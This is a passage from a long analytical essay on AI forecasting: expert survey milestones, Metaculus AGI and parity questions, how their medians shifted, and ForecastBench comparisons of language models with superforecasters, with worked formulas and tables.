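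Alexander used a simpler check, comparing the date of each milestone with the experts' median forecast. Six came earlier than expected and six later, and only one miss fell outside the experts' 90% range. Alexander called this accuracy "mind-boggling". He then checked the 2022 survey, which put the same questions to a mostly new group of researchers, and found that nine milestones came early and none late, with eight of the nine outside the 90% range. ChatGPT met five of them about three months after the survey closed, although the median forecasts for those five had been four to ten years. The respondents also expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019.

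Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, whatever year it is. An answer of "about six years" would have looked prescient in 2016 but foolish in 2022. Some of the 2022 errors might also reflect disagreements about the criteria. Pluribus played six-handed poker online and never entered a tournament, so a respondent could reasonably have thought the milestone had not been met. This explanation is weaker for the ChatGPT milestones. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI experts again predicted slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months, though they did better than superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events.

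The word "feasible" makes the grading harder still. In both surveys, the experts expected AI to beat people at the video game Angry Birds sooner than almost anything else, and by 2023 it had not. But no large laboratory had seriously tried, so the feat may have been feasible, as forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a related survey run in 2019, replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public". This is much easier to check, but it makes the forecast depend partly on whether anyone tries.

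Assessments of the older milestones differed. Zhang and colleagues counted poker and beating professional testers at all Atari games as met by the start of 2022, and credited the Atari result to DeepMind's Agent57. Alexander listed Atari as not met, and dated two milestones that Zhang and colleagues had left out, Python code and sorting unfamiliar images into groups, to 2021.

### Speech transcription

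The transcription milestone requires a system to handle speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" at the level of "a typical human". Researchers normally measure transcription by word error rate, which is

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the transcriber substituted, left out and wrongly inserted, and N is the number of words in a reference transcript. For many years the standard test was Switchboard, a set of telephone calls between strangers about an assigned topic. It usually came with a harder set, CallHome, in which people talk to friends and relatives.

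In October 2016, less than four months after Grace's survey closed, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity on these recordings. IBM researchers then measured human performance again and, in March 2017, published much lower error rates for people.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
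| IBM's best human transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Both companies used professional transcribers. Microsoft added the recordings to its transcribers' ordinary weekly work without comment, and one person typed a transcript and a second corrected it. IBM had three people transcribe the calls and a fourth check their work, and reported the result for the most accurate of the three. Microsoft's figure is therefore roughly the accuracy a customer would get from a professional service on a normal day, and IBM's is closer to what a very good transcriber can achieve. The two figures differ by 4.5 percentage points on CallHome, far more than the 0.3 by which Microsoft's system beat its own transcribers.

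Microsoft got its Switchboard error rate down to 5.1% in August 2017, matching IBM's figure, and announced parity again. The error rate probably couldn't fall much further. An often-quoted estimate from 1997 put human error on Switchboard at 4%, and careful transcribers working independently on similar calls disagreed on a little over 4% of words. Switchboard therefore has a noise ceiling, much like SuperGLUE's.

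None of this shows that a system had met the milestone, because most of the callers were Americans on a reasonably clear line and the people in the comparison were professionals. Researchers at Baidu had come closer to the milestone's conditions in 2015, when they paid online crowdworkers to transcribe short clips and kept the better of two attempts at each. The workers got 5.8% of words wrong on clear readings from audiobooks, 11.8% on speech recorded in noisy places and 22% on speech with Indian accents. Baidu's system, Deep Speech 2, did about as well as the workers on the clear readings and the Indian accents, but it made nearly twice as many errors on the noisy recordings.

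Both graders of the 2016 forecasts counted the transcription milestone as met by 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser. OpenAI compared Whisper with professional transcription services on 25 recordings and described it as "very close to human-level accuracy". Transcribers working without software beat it by a fraction of a percentage point. One reader of the earlier grading objected that Whisper was still behind the best transcribers, but withdrew the objection after rereading the milestone, which requires only the performance of a typical human. If Whisper is nearly as good as professionals, it is very likely better than most people.

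That argument addresses which human to compare against, but not the noise. Another reader tried Whisper on a noisy recording of accented speech, thought the result was worse than a typical person's, and would have resolved the milestone "no". One clip doesn't settle the question, but it does test the noisy conditions in the milestone, which a comparison on cleaner recordings cannot.

Later systems are considerably better, though their error rates still depend on the recording. In mid-2025 NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen led a public ranking of speech recognisers on the website Hugging Face, with an average error rate of 5.6% over eight English test sets. It got 1.6% of words wrong on clear audiobook readings, compared with 5.8% for Baidu's crowdworkers on the same kind of readings, so machines are well ahead of ordinary people on clear speech. It got about 10% wrong on recordings of meetings, for which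 the ranking has no human score.

The experts' accuracy on this milestone depends on which of these comparisons counts. Grace's method of combining the answers gives a forecast of early 2024, while the plain median that Alexander used is 2026. If Whisper met the milestone in 2022, the forecast was two to four years too late. A question about "human parity on Switchboard", with Microsoft's transcribers as the baseline, would have resolved in 2016.

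### Two ways of asking about everything

The surveys also include two targets that cover all human work. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labour" is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern feasibility rather than adoption. Both are stricter than "human-level" suggests, because a machine that only equalled people at everything would meet neither.

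High-level machine intelligence and full automation are almost the same target. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can presumably do every job, since jobs are made up of tasks. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, or at most slightly later if combining the tasks is difficult. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the combined forecast reaches 50% decades later for full automation than for high-level machine intelligence.

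| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Separate random groups answered the two questions, 1,714 people for the first and 774 for the second, so individual researchers were not contradicting themselves. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap but point out two differences in the questions. The survey told only the first group to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before giving a date for all jobs, the second group forecast the automation of four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job first may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs.

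A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The survey also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating from those answers gives a median of 19 years, much closer to the combined forecast of 24 years for high-level machine intelligence than to the 93 years for full automation.

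In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) treats the two targets as two framings of one question and pools the answers, which gives a median of 2073. One reason for pooling is that readers otherwise choose whichever date they like. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, 13 gave neither date, six gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence, one gave both, and none gave only the later date.

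The argument against pooling is that 2073 averages two sets of answers that can't both be right about the same event, so it isn't a forecast of anything in particular. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already pool answers from the two ways of asking about probabilities, which also disagree, and that keeping the dates separate doesn't stop people from quoting only one. These are good reasons to give a combined figure when there is room for only one number, but they don't explain the gap. A reader who wants to know what researchers believe needs to see both dates.

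Loosening the definition did not bring the date forward either. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them that year. The median forecast was 2060. Reanalysing the 2016 answers in the same way gave 2058 for the stricter target of doing every task better and more cheaply. The two groups answered three years apart, so a change in general outlook might have hidden the effect of the definition. Still, the forecast for the much easier target was two years later, while forecasts for two nearly identical targets are about 70 years apart. Respondents seem to be influenced by how a question feels at least as much as by what it specifies.

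AI Impacts said in October 2025, in the *FAQ* on its survey methods, that a fourth survey in the series had taken place in 2024 and that results were "coming soon". More recent expert forecasts come from another group, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its target compares AI with professionals at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the person. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree the target had been met before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it is met. That date is three years later than the 2023 survey's date for every task, even though the target leaves out all physical work.

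### Milestones as stand-ins for human-level AI

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2047 or 2116, but some of the milestones were expected much sooner. Grace and colleagues suggested in 2017 that those due within ten years would provide evidence about how reliable individual experts are. That evidence applies to the later dates only if experts who are right about laundry or transcription are also more likely to be right about human-level AI.

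Zhang and colleagues checked whether the two kinds of forecast go together, using 782 milestone forecasts from 266 people in the 2019 survey. Their model is essentially

log Mᵢⱼ = aⱼ + b log Hᵢ + error,

where Mᵢⱼ is the number of years until respondent i thinks milestone j has a 50% chance, Hᵢ is the same respondent's number of years until human-level machine intelligence, and aⱼ allows some milestones to be harder than others. If researchers who expect human-level AI in half the time also expect every milestone in half the time, b is 1. If the two forecasts have nothing to do with each other, b is 0.

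The estimate of b was 0.067, with a standard error of 0.165. Taken at face value, this means that someone who expects human-level AI to take twice as long expects the milestones to take only about 5% longer. The 95% interval for b is about −0.26 to 0.39, so the true figure could be as high as 30%, but the data rule out anything close to a proportional link.

One explanation is that researchers don't regard the milestones as steps towards human-level AI. A person can easily think that machines will soon fold laundry but won't do every job for another century. Another explanation is that the answers are noisy. If different wording would have greatly changed a respondent's date for human-level AI, that date is a poor measure of what the respondent believes, and this pulls b towards zero even when the underlying beliefs are connected. The large framing effects make the second explanation quite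 plausible, but it gives no more reason to rely on the forecasts than the first.

The average forecasts for the milestones and for human-level AI are also only loosely connected. Between 2016 and 2019, the forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier, despite the stricter condition that a milestone be "achieved and made public", while the forecast date for human-level AI hardly changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for the 32 milestones moved earlier by one year on average, while the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier by 13 years.

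These are correlations between opinions, and the technologies themselves may be more closely linked. But the experts' forecasts don't provide evidence of that link, so a question writer who wants a milestone to stand in for human-level AI needs separate evidence. A good record of forecasting the milestones also doesn't make someone's predicted date for human-level AI more credible. The milestones are more useful as targets in their own right. For example, a transcription company has good reason to care when software will match its staff on noisy calls, and it could test that on its own recordings.

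## Metaculus questions on general AI and human-machine parity

The surveys' broadest target, "every task", gives respondents no specific task to picture. Three long-running Metaculus questions instead define machine intelligence by a short list of tests, most of which a small team could run in a week. Roughly two to three thousand people have forecast each question, and journalists and researchers often quote the results as dates for AGI.

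In *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, Anthony (2016) proposed a two-hour exam for a machine and three graduate students. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) set four tests for a single system to pass. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) set four harder tests.

| Question | Test | Whose performance sets the level | Met by late 2026? | Who has a reason to run it |
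|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Turing test of the Loebner Silver standard | People who chat alongside the machine | Disputed | Academics, since the contest has ended |
| | Winograd test, 90% | People, who score above 90% | Yes | Developers, mostly in the past |
| | Mathematics SAT, 75th percentile | That year's students | Score reached, training rule unchecked | Developers, mostly in the past |
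| | *Montezuma's Revenge*, 24 rooms | In theory, a typical graduate | No accepted demonstration | Hobbyists |
| General AI | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | People who chat alongside the machine | No accepted demonstration | Academics |
| | Building a model Ferrari | Nobody in particular | No accepted demonstration | Robotics companies, perhaps |
| | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Fixed scores | Average reached, weakest subject doubtful | Few people, since newer tests exist |
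| | Programming problems, 90% | Fixed score | Probably within reach | Few people, since newer tests exist |
| Parity | Two-hour exam | Three graduate students | No accepted result | Nobody in particular |

### Four tests for "weakly general AI"

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the rules of the weaker question, which describe all four tests as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". That description doesn't quite fit the mathematics test, which comes from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The system has to reach the 75th percentile of that year's students, which three quarters of them miss.

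The Winograd test, a harder relative of SuperGLUE's pronoun task, is the easiest to settle, because few people now doubt that a leading model could get the required 90%. The task is to identify what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to.

The SAT clause is less settled, because only its score requirement has clearly been met. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 700 on the mathematics section in 2023, when the threshold was around 600. But the rules also require that a model's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Most leading models probably break this rule, since practice papers are widely available online, but outsiders cannot check because developers rarely disclose their training data.

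*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 Atari game in which an explorer collects keys in an underground maze. The system must learn it from the screen and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play. At the console's 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. Researchers commonly trained programs on Atari games for 200 million frames, and DeepMind's Agent57 used billions. A language model could also draw on walkthroughs of the game, which were presumably in its training data. The rules limit hours of play but don't cover training on text, so it's unclear whether using walkthroughs would count as learning the game.

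Laboratories had largely moved on from Atari by the time their models could do the other tests, and a company gains very little by going back, so the Atari clause could keep the Metaculus question open for a trivial reason. Some hobbyists have tried anyway. The post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes trying games on OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, partly because this clause was keeping the question open. The post describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, went through the list of tests and found only the Atari game left, according to Blockchain News.

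One unattempted test can hold up the whole bundle because the bundle comes true only when its last clause does. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which the four clauses come true, the date for the question is

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄),

and the probability that everything has happened by some year can't exceed the probability for the slowest clause. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure of each of the other three tests by 2028 but gives only a 40% chance that anyone will have shown a system clearing the maze. The forecast for the bundle is then 40% at most. If a new model turns out to be far better at mathematics, the forecaster has almost no reason to change that number.

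The rules also require a "unified" system, which can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what it sees while playing a video game. An Atari program attached to a chatbot therefore wouldn't qualify. This requirement is easy to miss when tallying what "AI" can do. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against many proposed tests of general intelligence, but it had results only from earlier GPT models for Turing's test. It warns that abilities shown by several systems aren't necessarily abilities of one.

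A developer's "confident credible statement" that its system meets the criteria is enough to resolve the question, even without a demonstration. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the vote comes much later. A model that is already public might therefore turn out to have met the target months before anyone checked.

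### The Turing test as a target

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that judges exchange typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen computer and try to tell which is which. The person sets the human level in this test. From 1991 the Loebner Prize, an annual contest, put the proposal into practice and offered a silver medal to the first program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a text conversation. No program won the medal, and the contest last ran in 2019.

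The weaker question requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so another organiser could run one. But the contest determined who the judges were, how long they had and how many of them a program had to fool. Without the contest, people can dispute whether a test was of the right type. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened in September 2021 and resolved a month later with only five forecasters, presumably because the contest had lapsed.

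The best-known recent test is reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), which describes two randomised, preregistered experiments, one with undergraduates and one with paid online participants. Each judge had five minutes to chat with another participant and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was human. If the two were equally convincing, judges would pick the machine half the time.

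| System | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with instructions to play a humanlike character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without those instructions | 21% |

The result for LLaMa was not significantly different from 50%, the rate expected from guessing. GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the people it was up against, so the judges must have had a mistaken idea of how people chat with strangers. Without the instructions, judges picked GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that mostly turns the user's sentences into questions, even though GPT-4o is vastly more capable at almost everything else.

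Whether these results satisfy the Loebner clause is a matter of judgement. Mollick evidently thought they did. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had argued two years before the experiment that this would be the hardest of the four clauses, because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the machine fail. Jones and Bergen's judges were trying, but they were amateurs and had only five minutes. An expert given an hour would probably have identified the machine more often.

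A much stricter version dates from 2002, when Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

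Under the rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, a committee appoints three judges and three human "foils". Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, or 24 hours in total across the judges. The judges then decide whether each candidate is a person or a machine, and rank all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human and have a median rank at least as high as those of two of the three foils, so it could still fail if all three judges took it for a person but ranked it last.

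Judges and foils must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, which rules out a judge who consults a chatbot. This keeps the human level where it was in 2002, a precaution that few later questions take. The bet also has a deadline and two parties with a stake in the result. Even so, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil only a 60% chance in July 2025, months after Jones and Bergen's results were published. The market pays out only on an announcement by the Long Now Foundation, so traders had to consider whether anyone would organise the test as well as whether a machine could pass it.

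"Passing" can also be much easier than this. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) counts a pass if at least half the judges find the AI more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. An AI could therefore pass even if most judges found most of the people more human than the AI. The median forecast in October 2025 was May 2029.

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the Turing test's great advantage as a target is that developers can't train on the questions beforehand. When a benchmark has fixed questions, developers end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly. But the article doubts that fooling people is a useful ability to measure. A machine taking the test has to hide what it does better than people, because instantly multiplying ten-digit numbers, for example, would give it away. The article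 proposes that judges should still be free to ask for anything, but should test whether the machine can do useful work.

### The stronger question

Barnett's question has the same form as the weaker one, but the two have no tests in common. A system that met all of Barnett's criteria might never have played *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the rules allow "general AI" to arrive before "weakly general AI".

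Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Barnett's criteria. In the two-hour Turing test, participants can send text, images and audio files. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the humans and to try to unmask the machine. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed.

For the second test, the system has to control a robot that follows written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car. The assembly must be "satisfactory", and the criteria set no time limit. Every task is supposed to be possible for "at least some humans", and many hobbyists can build a model car.

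It is harder to find a person who could pass the third test. It uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to virology, and requires 90% on average and at least 75% in every subject. The dataset's creators estimated that specialists would score about 90%, but this assumes a different specialist for each subject, so the standard is closer to the combined knowledge of many specialists than to that of one person.

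Leading models had reached the 90% average by the end of 2024. The minimum for each subject may be harder to meet because some of the test questions are flawed. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked samples from MMLU in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, such as a wrong official answer or more than one right answer. If that sample is typical, the noise ceiling for virology could be below the required 75%, and even a system that understood the subject perfectly would fail.

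The fourth test has the same weakness. It requires a system to solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS dataset, with one attempt at each. *Forecasting AGI*, written after OpenAI announced its o3 model, concluded that robotics was probably the limiting factor, as long as APPS doesn't contain too many errors. Few developers still report APPS scores, since newer coding tests have replaced it, so someone would have to run the test specifically to resolve the question.

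Barnett's question can resolve more easily than the weaker one when a test has not been attempted. In the weaker question, the author and two experts vote only if people dispute a claim. In Barnett's, such a vote is one of three independent routes to resolution, along with a full demonstration and a credible statement from the developers, and whichever comes first counts. The three voters could in principle decide that a system meets the criteria without anyone having tested it on the model car.

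### The parity exam

Anthony's 2016 question uses a single exam instead of the bundle. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* quotes most of its rules. In a two-hour exam, three expert interviewers send the same questions to the machine and to three graduate students from a top-25 research university, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Someone with no stake in the outcome marks the answers without knowing who gave them, and the machine passes if it outscores at least two of the students.

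Unlike a Turing test, the exam doesn't reward the machine for sounding human. The interviewers write the questions to favour the students and can choose any subject, so they can look for whatever the machine is worst at. "Parity" on such an exam is therefore a stricter standard than matching graduate students on ordinary questions in their fields. It is also narrower than the word suggests, because the exam can only test what fits into two hours of question and answer.

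The students and the machine have full access to the internet, which in 2016 meant search engines and reference works. The rules forbid consulting other people but not other AI systems, so a student today could paste the questions into a chatbot, and the machine would then be compared with a student using an AI assistant. To prevent this, the creator of the Manifold version banned other AI systems and asked the organisers to remove the AI-written answers above Google's search results.

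Nobody has an obvious reason to hold this exam. It would cost little, but a laboratory that wants to show off a model can publish benchmark scores without risking embarrassment in front of three experts. The Manifold version allows for the possibility that nobody holds the exam. It resolves "yes" if a machine passes before 2030 and "no" if a leading system fails in 2029. If neither happens, it resolves to the creator's own estimate of the probability that an existing system could have passed. Traders gave it 74%. The fallback guarantees an answer, but it also makes traders guess what the creator will believe in 2030.

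On Metaculus, the community's forecast for parity before 2040 was 96% in late November 2025. Forecasters answer this question with a probability, so it has no median date. A year earlier, Anthony's question had a median of 97.5% and a mean of 83.2%, so a minority of forecasters gave much lower numbers. Some of them may have doubted that machines would be good enough, and others that anyone would hold the exam, but the forecasts don't distinguish between these reasons.

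### How the medians have moved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports a median of January 2026 for the weaker date question, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians for both questions as of October 2022. The other figures are from Metaculus itself.

| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
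|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Around 2050 | Not yet open |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Winter of 2024–25 | Around the end of 2026 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| July to October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both questions were still open at the last of these readings. The middle half of forecasters' probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weaker question and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the stronger one.

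Up to 2024 the medians moved earlier as AI improved, as one would expect. After that the weaker question's median moved later, although AI was improving faster than ever. The median date was about two years away in the winter of 2024–25, in October 2025 and in June 2026.

That is how a forecast should behave if the remaining obstacle is that nobody has turned up with a demonstration. Suppose the chance of a resolution is the same p in every coming year. The chance that the question is still open after t years is (1 − p)^t, and the median is the t at which this equals one half:

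t = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p).

With p at 29%, t is two years. If a year passes and nothing happens, p is unchanged and the median is still two years away, so the forecast date moves a year later. Three readings are too few to prove that forecasters were thinking this way, and by the autumn of 2026 the median was only about a year away. But the pattern is hard to explain if the forecast tracked the general ability of AI systems.

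Delays can also affect other questions. One Metaculus question is about how many months will pass between the creation of a "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI, and its median forecast was 28.1 months in the second half of 2026. If the interval starts only when an AI finishes *Montezuma's Revenge*, it will be shorter than the one forecasters presumably had in mind, and could be negative.

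### Dates for "AGI"

Many people who cite these medians leave out the tests. The Decoder's headline described the weaker question as being about "human-like AI", and its article describes both date questions as being about AGI. The weaker question's wording partly encouraged this, because an early version defined the four tests as "an artificial general intelligence". Manifold's *AGI When?*, which supplies the date for a large clock on the site's AI page, resolves on an adversarial Turing test. Even people who know the rules mix them up. The hobbyist who tried games on Operator wrongly listed a two-hour Turing test among the weaker question's criteria.

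Critics object that the tests don't capture what makes AGI important. Each would take a person only hours, except the Atari game and perhaps the model car, and a system could pass them all without being able to do an office job for a month. *Forecasting AGI* calls Barnett's question only a rough proxy for this reason. It adds that the proxy could also fail in the other direction, since a system might do all intellectual work before any robot can build the car. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not be comfortable calling the successful system AGI, though very few people had traded.

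In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In the same few months, Metaculus forecasters did not expect even "weakly general AI" until 2027.

Forecasters may also have been predicting different things. Some probably worked through the clauses one by one, while others gave a date for their own idea of AGI. If many did the latter, the careful wording did not affect their forecasts, and the median mixes answers to different questions.

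The argument for fixed criteria is that the alternatives are worse. Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra was AGI, and AGI Society notes that neither he nor Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who also announced that AGI had arrived, named a test. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), makes a similar complaint about the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich scores his own predictions every year, and counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them came true. Of the previous year's ten, he marked two right, five partly right and three wrong. But the last of his nine new predictions is "AGI 2027", and Lee argues that it is the only one without a definition to score it by.

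Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* borrowed the name of the weaker Metaculus question but was to resolve on whether "industry experts" agreed that it had been reached. One trader wanted to bet but declined, saying that industry experts are biased and that the creator should have defined the term. Another bet on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" rule, which are requirements of the Metaculus question but don't appear in the market's own criteria.

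Fixed criteria let people score forecasts, even while the question is open. When The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, forecasters were putting half their probability on dates that have since passed without a resolution. Anyone can mark that half as wrong, but it's much less clear what the forecasters misjudged. A forecaster who judged AI progress perfectly but overestimated people's interest in an old Atari game would have made the same mistake.

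## ForecastBench and the date of parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well AI systems predict real events. Its software releases new questions every two weeks and updates the scores every night, whereas some Metaculus questions may stay open only because nobody runs the tests needed to resolve them. The people who set ForecastBench's human baseline took the test only once, in July 2024, and much of the argument over whether AI has caught up with them stems from this.

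### The questions and the people who answered them

Every ForecastBench question asks for the probability of something not yet known, so a model can't have seen the answer in training. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) grades forecasts with the Brier score, the squared-error measure that one grader used on the 2016 survey. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

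Half of the questions in each round are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public statistics. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a certain 30 days than its 30-day average for the previous year. The other half are market questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, and are taken from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores on the two halves.

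Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each one 20 questions from a set of 200. They worked alone for about the first half, then could read and discuss one another's forecasts and answer more questions. Each question received about eight forecasts, and the median counted as the superforecasters' answer. For comparison, 500 members of the public each spent an hour on 20 questions. Lower scores indicate better forecasts.

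| Forecaster, 2024 | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Newer AI systems answer newer questions, and a raw Brier score depends heavily on how predictable the questions were. The institute therefore adjusts each score for the question's difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For a dataset question, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from how well all the forecasters did. AI models that took part in several rounds connect the early questions with later ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so any comparison between them depends entirely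 on these adjustments.

### How the baseline sets the date

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, put the superforecasters' adjusted score at 0.081 and the best model's, GPT-4.5's, at 0.101. The leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If a is the best model's score, h the human baseline and r the yearly improvement, the model's score after t years is a − rt. It reaches h when

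t = (a − h) / r = (0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 = 1.25 years.

The crossing date is January 2027 if the count starts in October 2025, or May 2026 if it starts at GPT-4.5's release in February 2025. Bastani and colleagues estimated November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They apparently fitted a line through successive leading models instead of starting from one of them.

Now suppose the human baseline is wrong, and should be h + e. The wait becomes

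(a − h − e) / r = t − e/r,

so an error of e in the baseline moves the date by e/r. Each thousandth of a Brier point is worth about three weeks. If the superforecasters' true score is 10% lower than the measured one, parity comes six months later. Being 10% too optimistic about the rate of progress would cost less than two months, because the gap is small compared with either score.

The 95% interval around the superforecasters' original score ran from 0.076 to 0.116, or 0.02 on either side. That margin equals 1.25 years of AI progress, which is as long as the projected wait for parity. The interval probably overstates the uncertainty, because some of its width comes from luck in which questions the organisers drew, and the difficulty adjustment should remove part of that effect.

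Replacing the superforecasters with the public changes the answer altogether. Both groups answered the same 200 questions, so the adjustment should leave the gap between them at about 0.025, which puts the public's median at roughly 0.106. Then

t = (0.101 − 0.106) / 0.016 ≈ −0.3 years,

and the crossing date is about four months before October 2025. This fits the rankings, in which the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. A forecast that AI would "match human forecasters" would have come true by October 2025 with one of ForecastBench's human baselines and not with the other, and the two are only about a year and a half of AI progress apart.

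Bastani and colleagues used their projection to judge between the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected AI to match top forecasters in one or two years, and the statistician Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15. At an improvement of 0.016 a year, a model that starts from 0.101 reaches a perfect score of zero in just over six years, so this trend could not have produced Silver's date with any human baseline. Silver could be right only if progress slowed, which it must do at some point because perfect prediction is impossible.

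### From projected parity to "likely parity"

The projected date varied over the following months. The institute had opened the benchmark to outside teams using any tools they liked, and by January 2026 the best entries were 0.017 behind the superforecasters. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds again projected parity for November 2026. One of the two leading entries, a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, scored 0.102, which was nominally worse than GPT-4.5's score in October even though the gap had narrowed. All the adjusted scores shift as the pool of questions changes, so only the differences between them are very informative.

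By March the date had slipped to March 2027. In the same month Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index, which is

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%,

so that 50% corresponds to always answering 50% and 100% to perfect foresight. The new scale leaves every ranking as it was, but it put the projected date at May 2027. A trend that is straight in Brier scores is curved in their square roots, so merely choosing a more readable unit delayed parity by two months.

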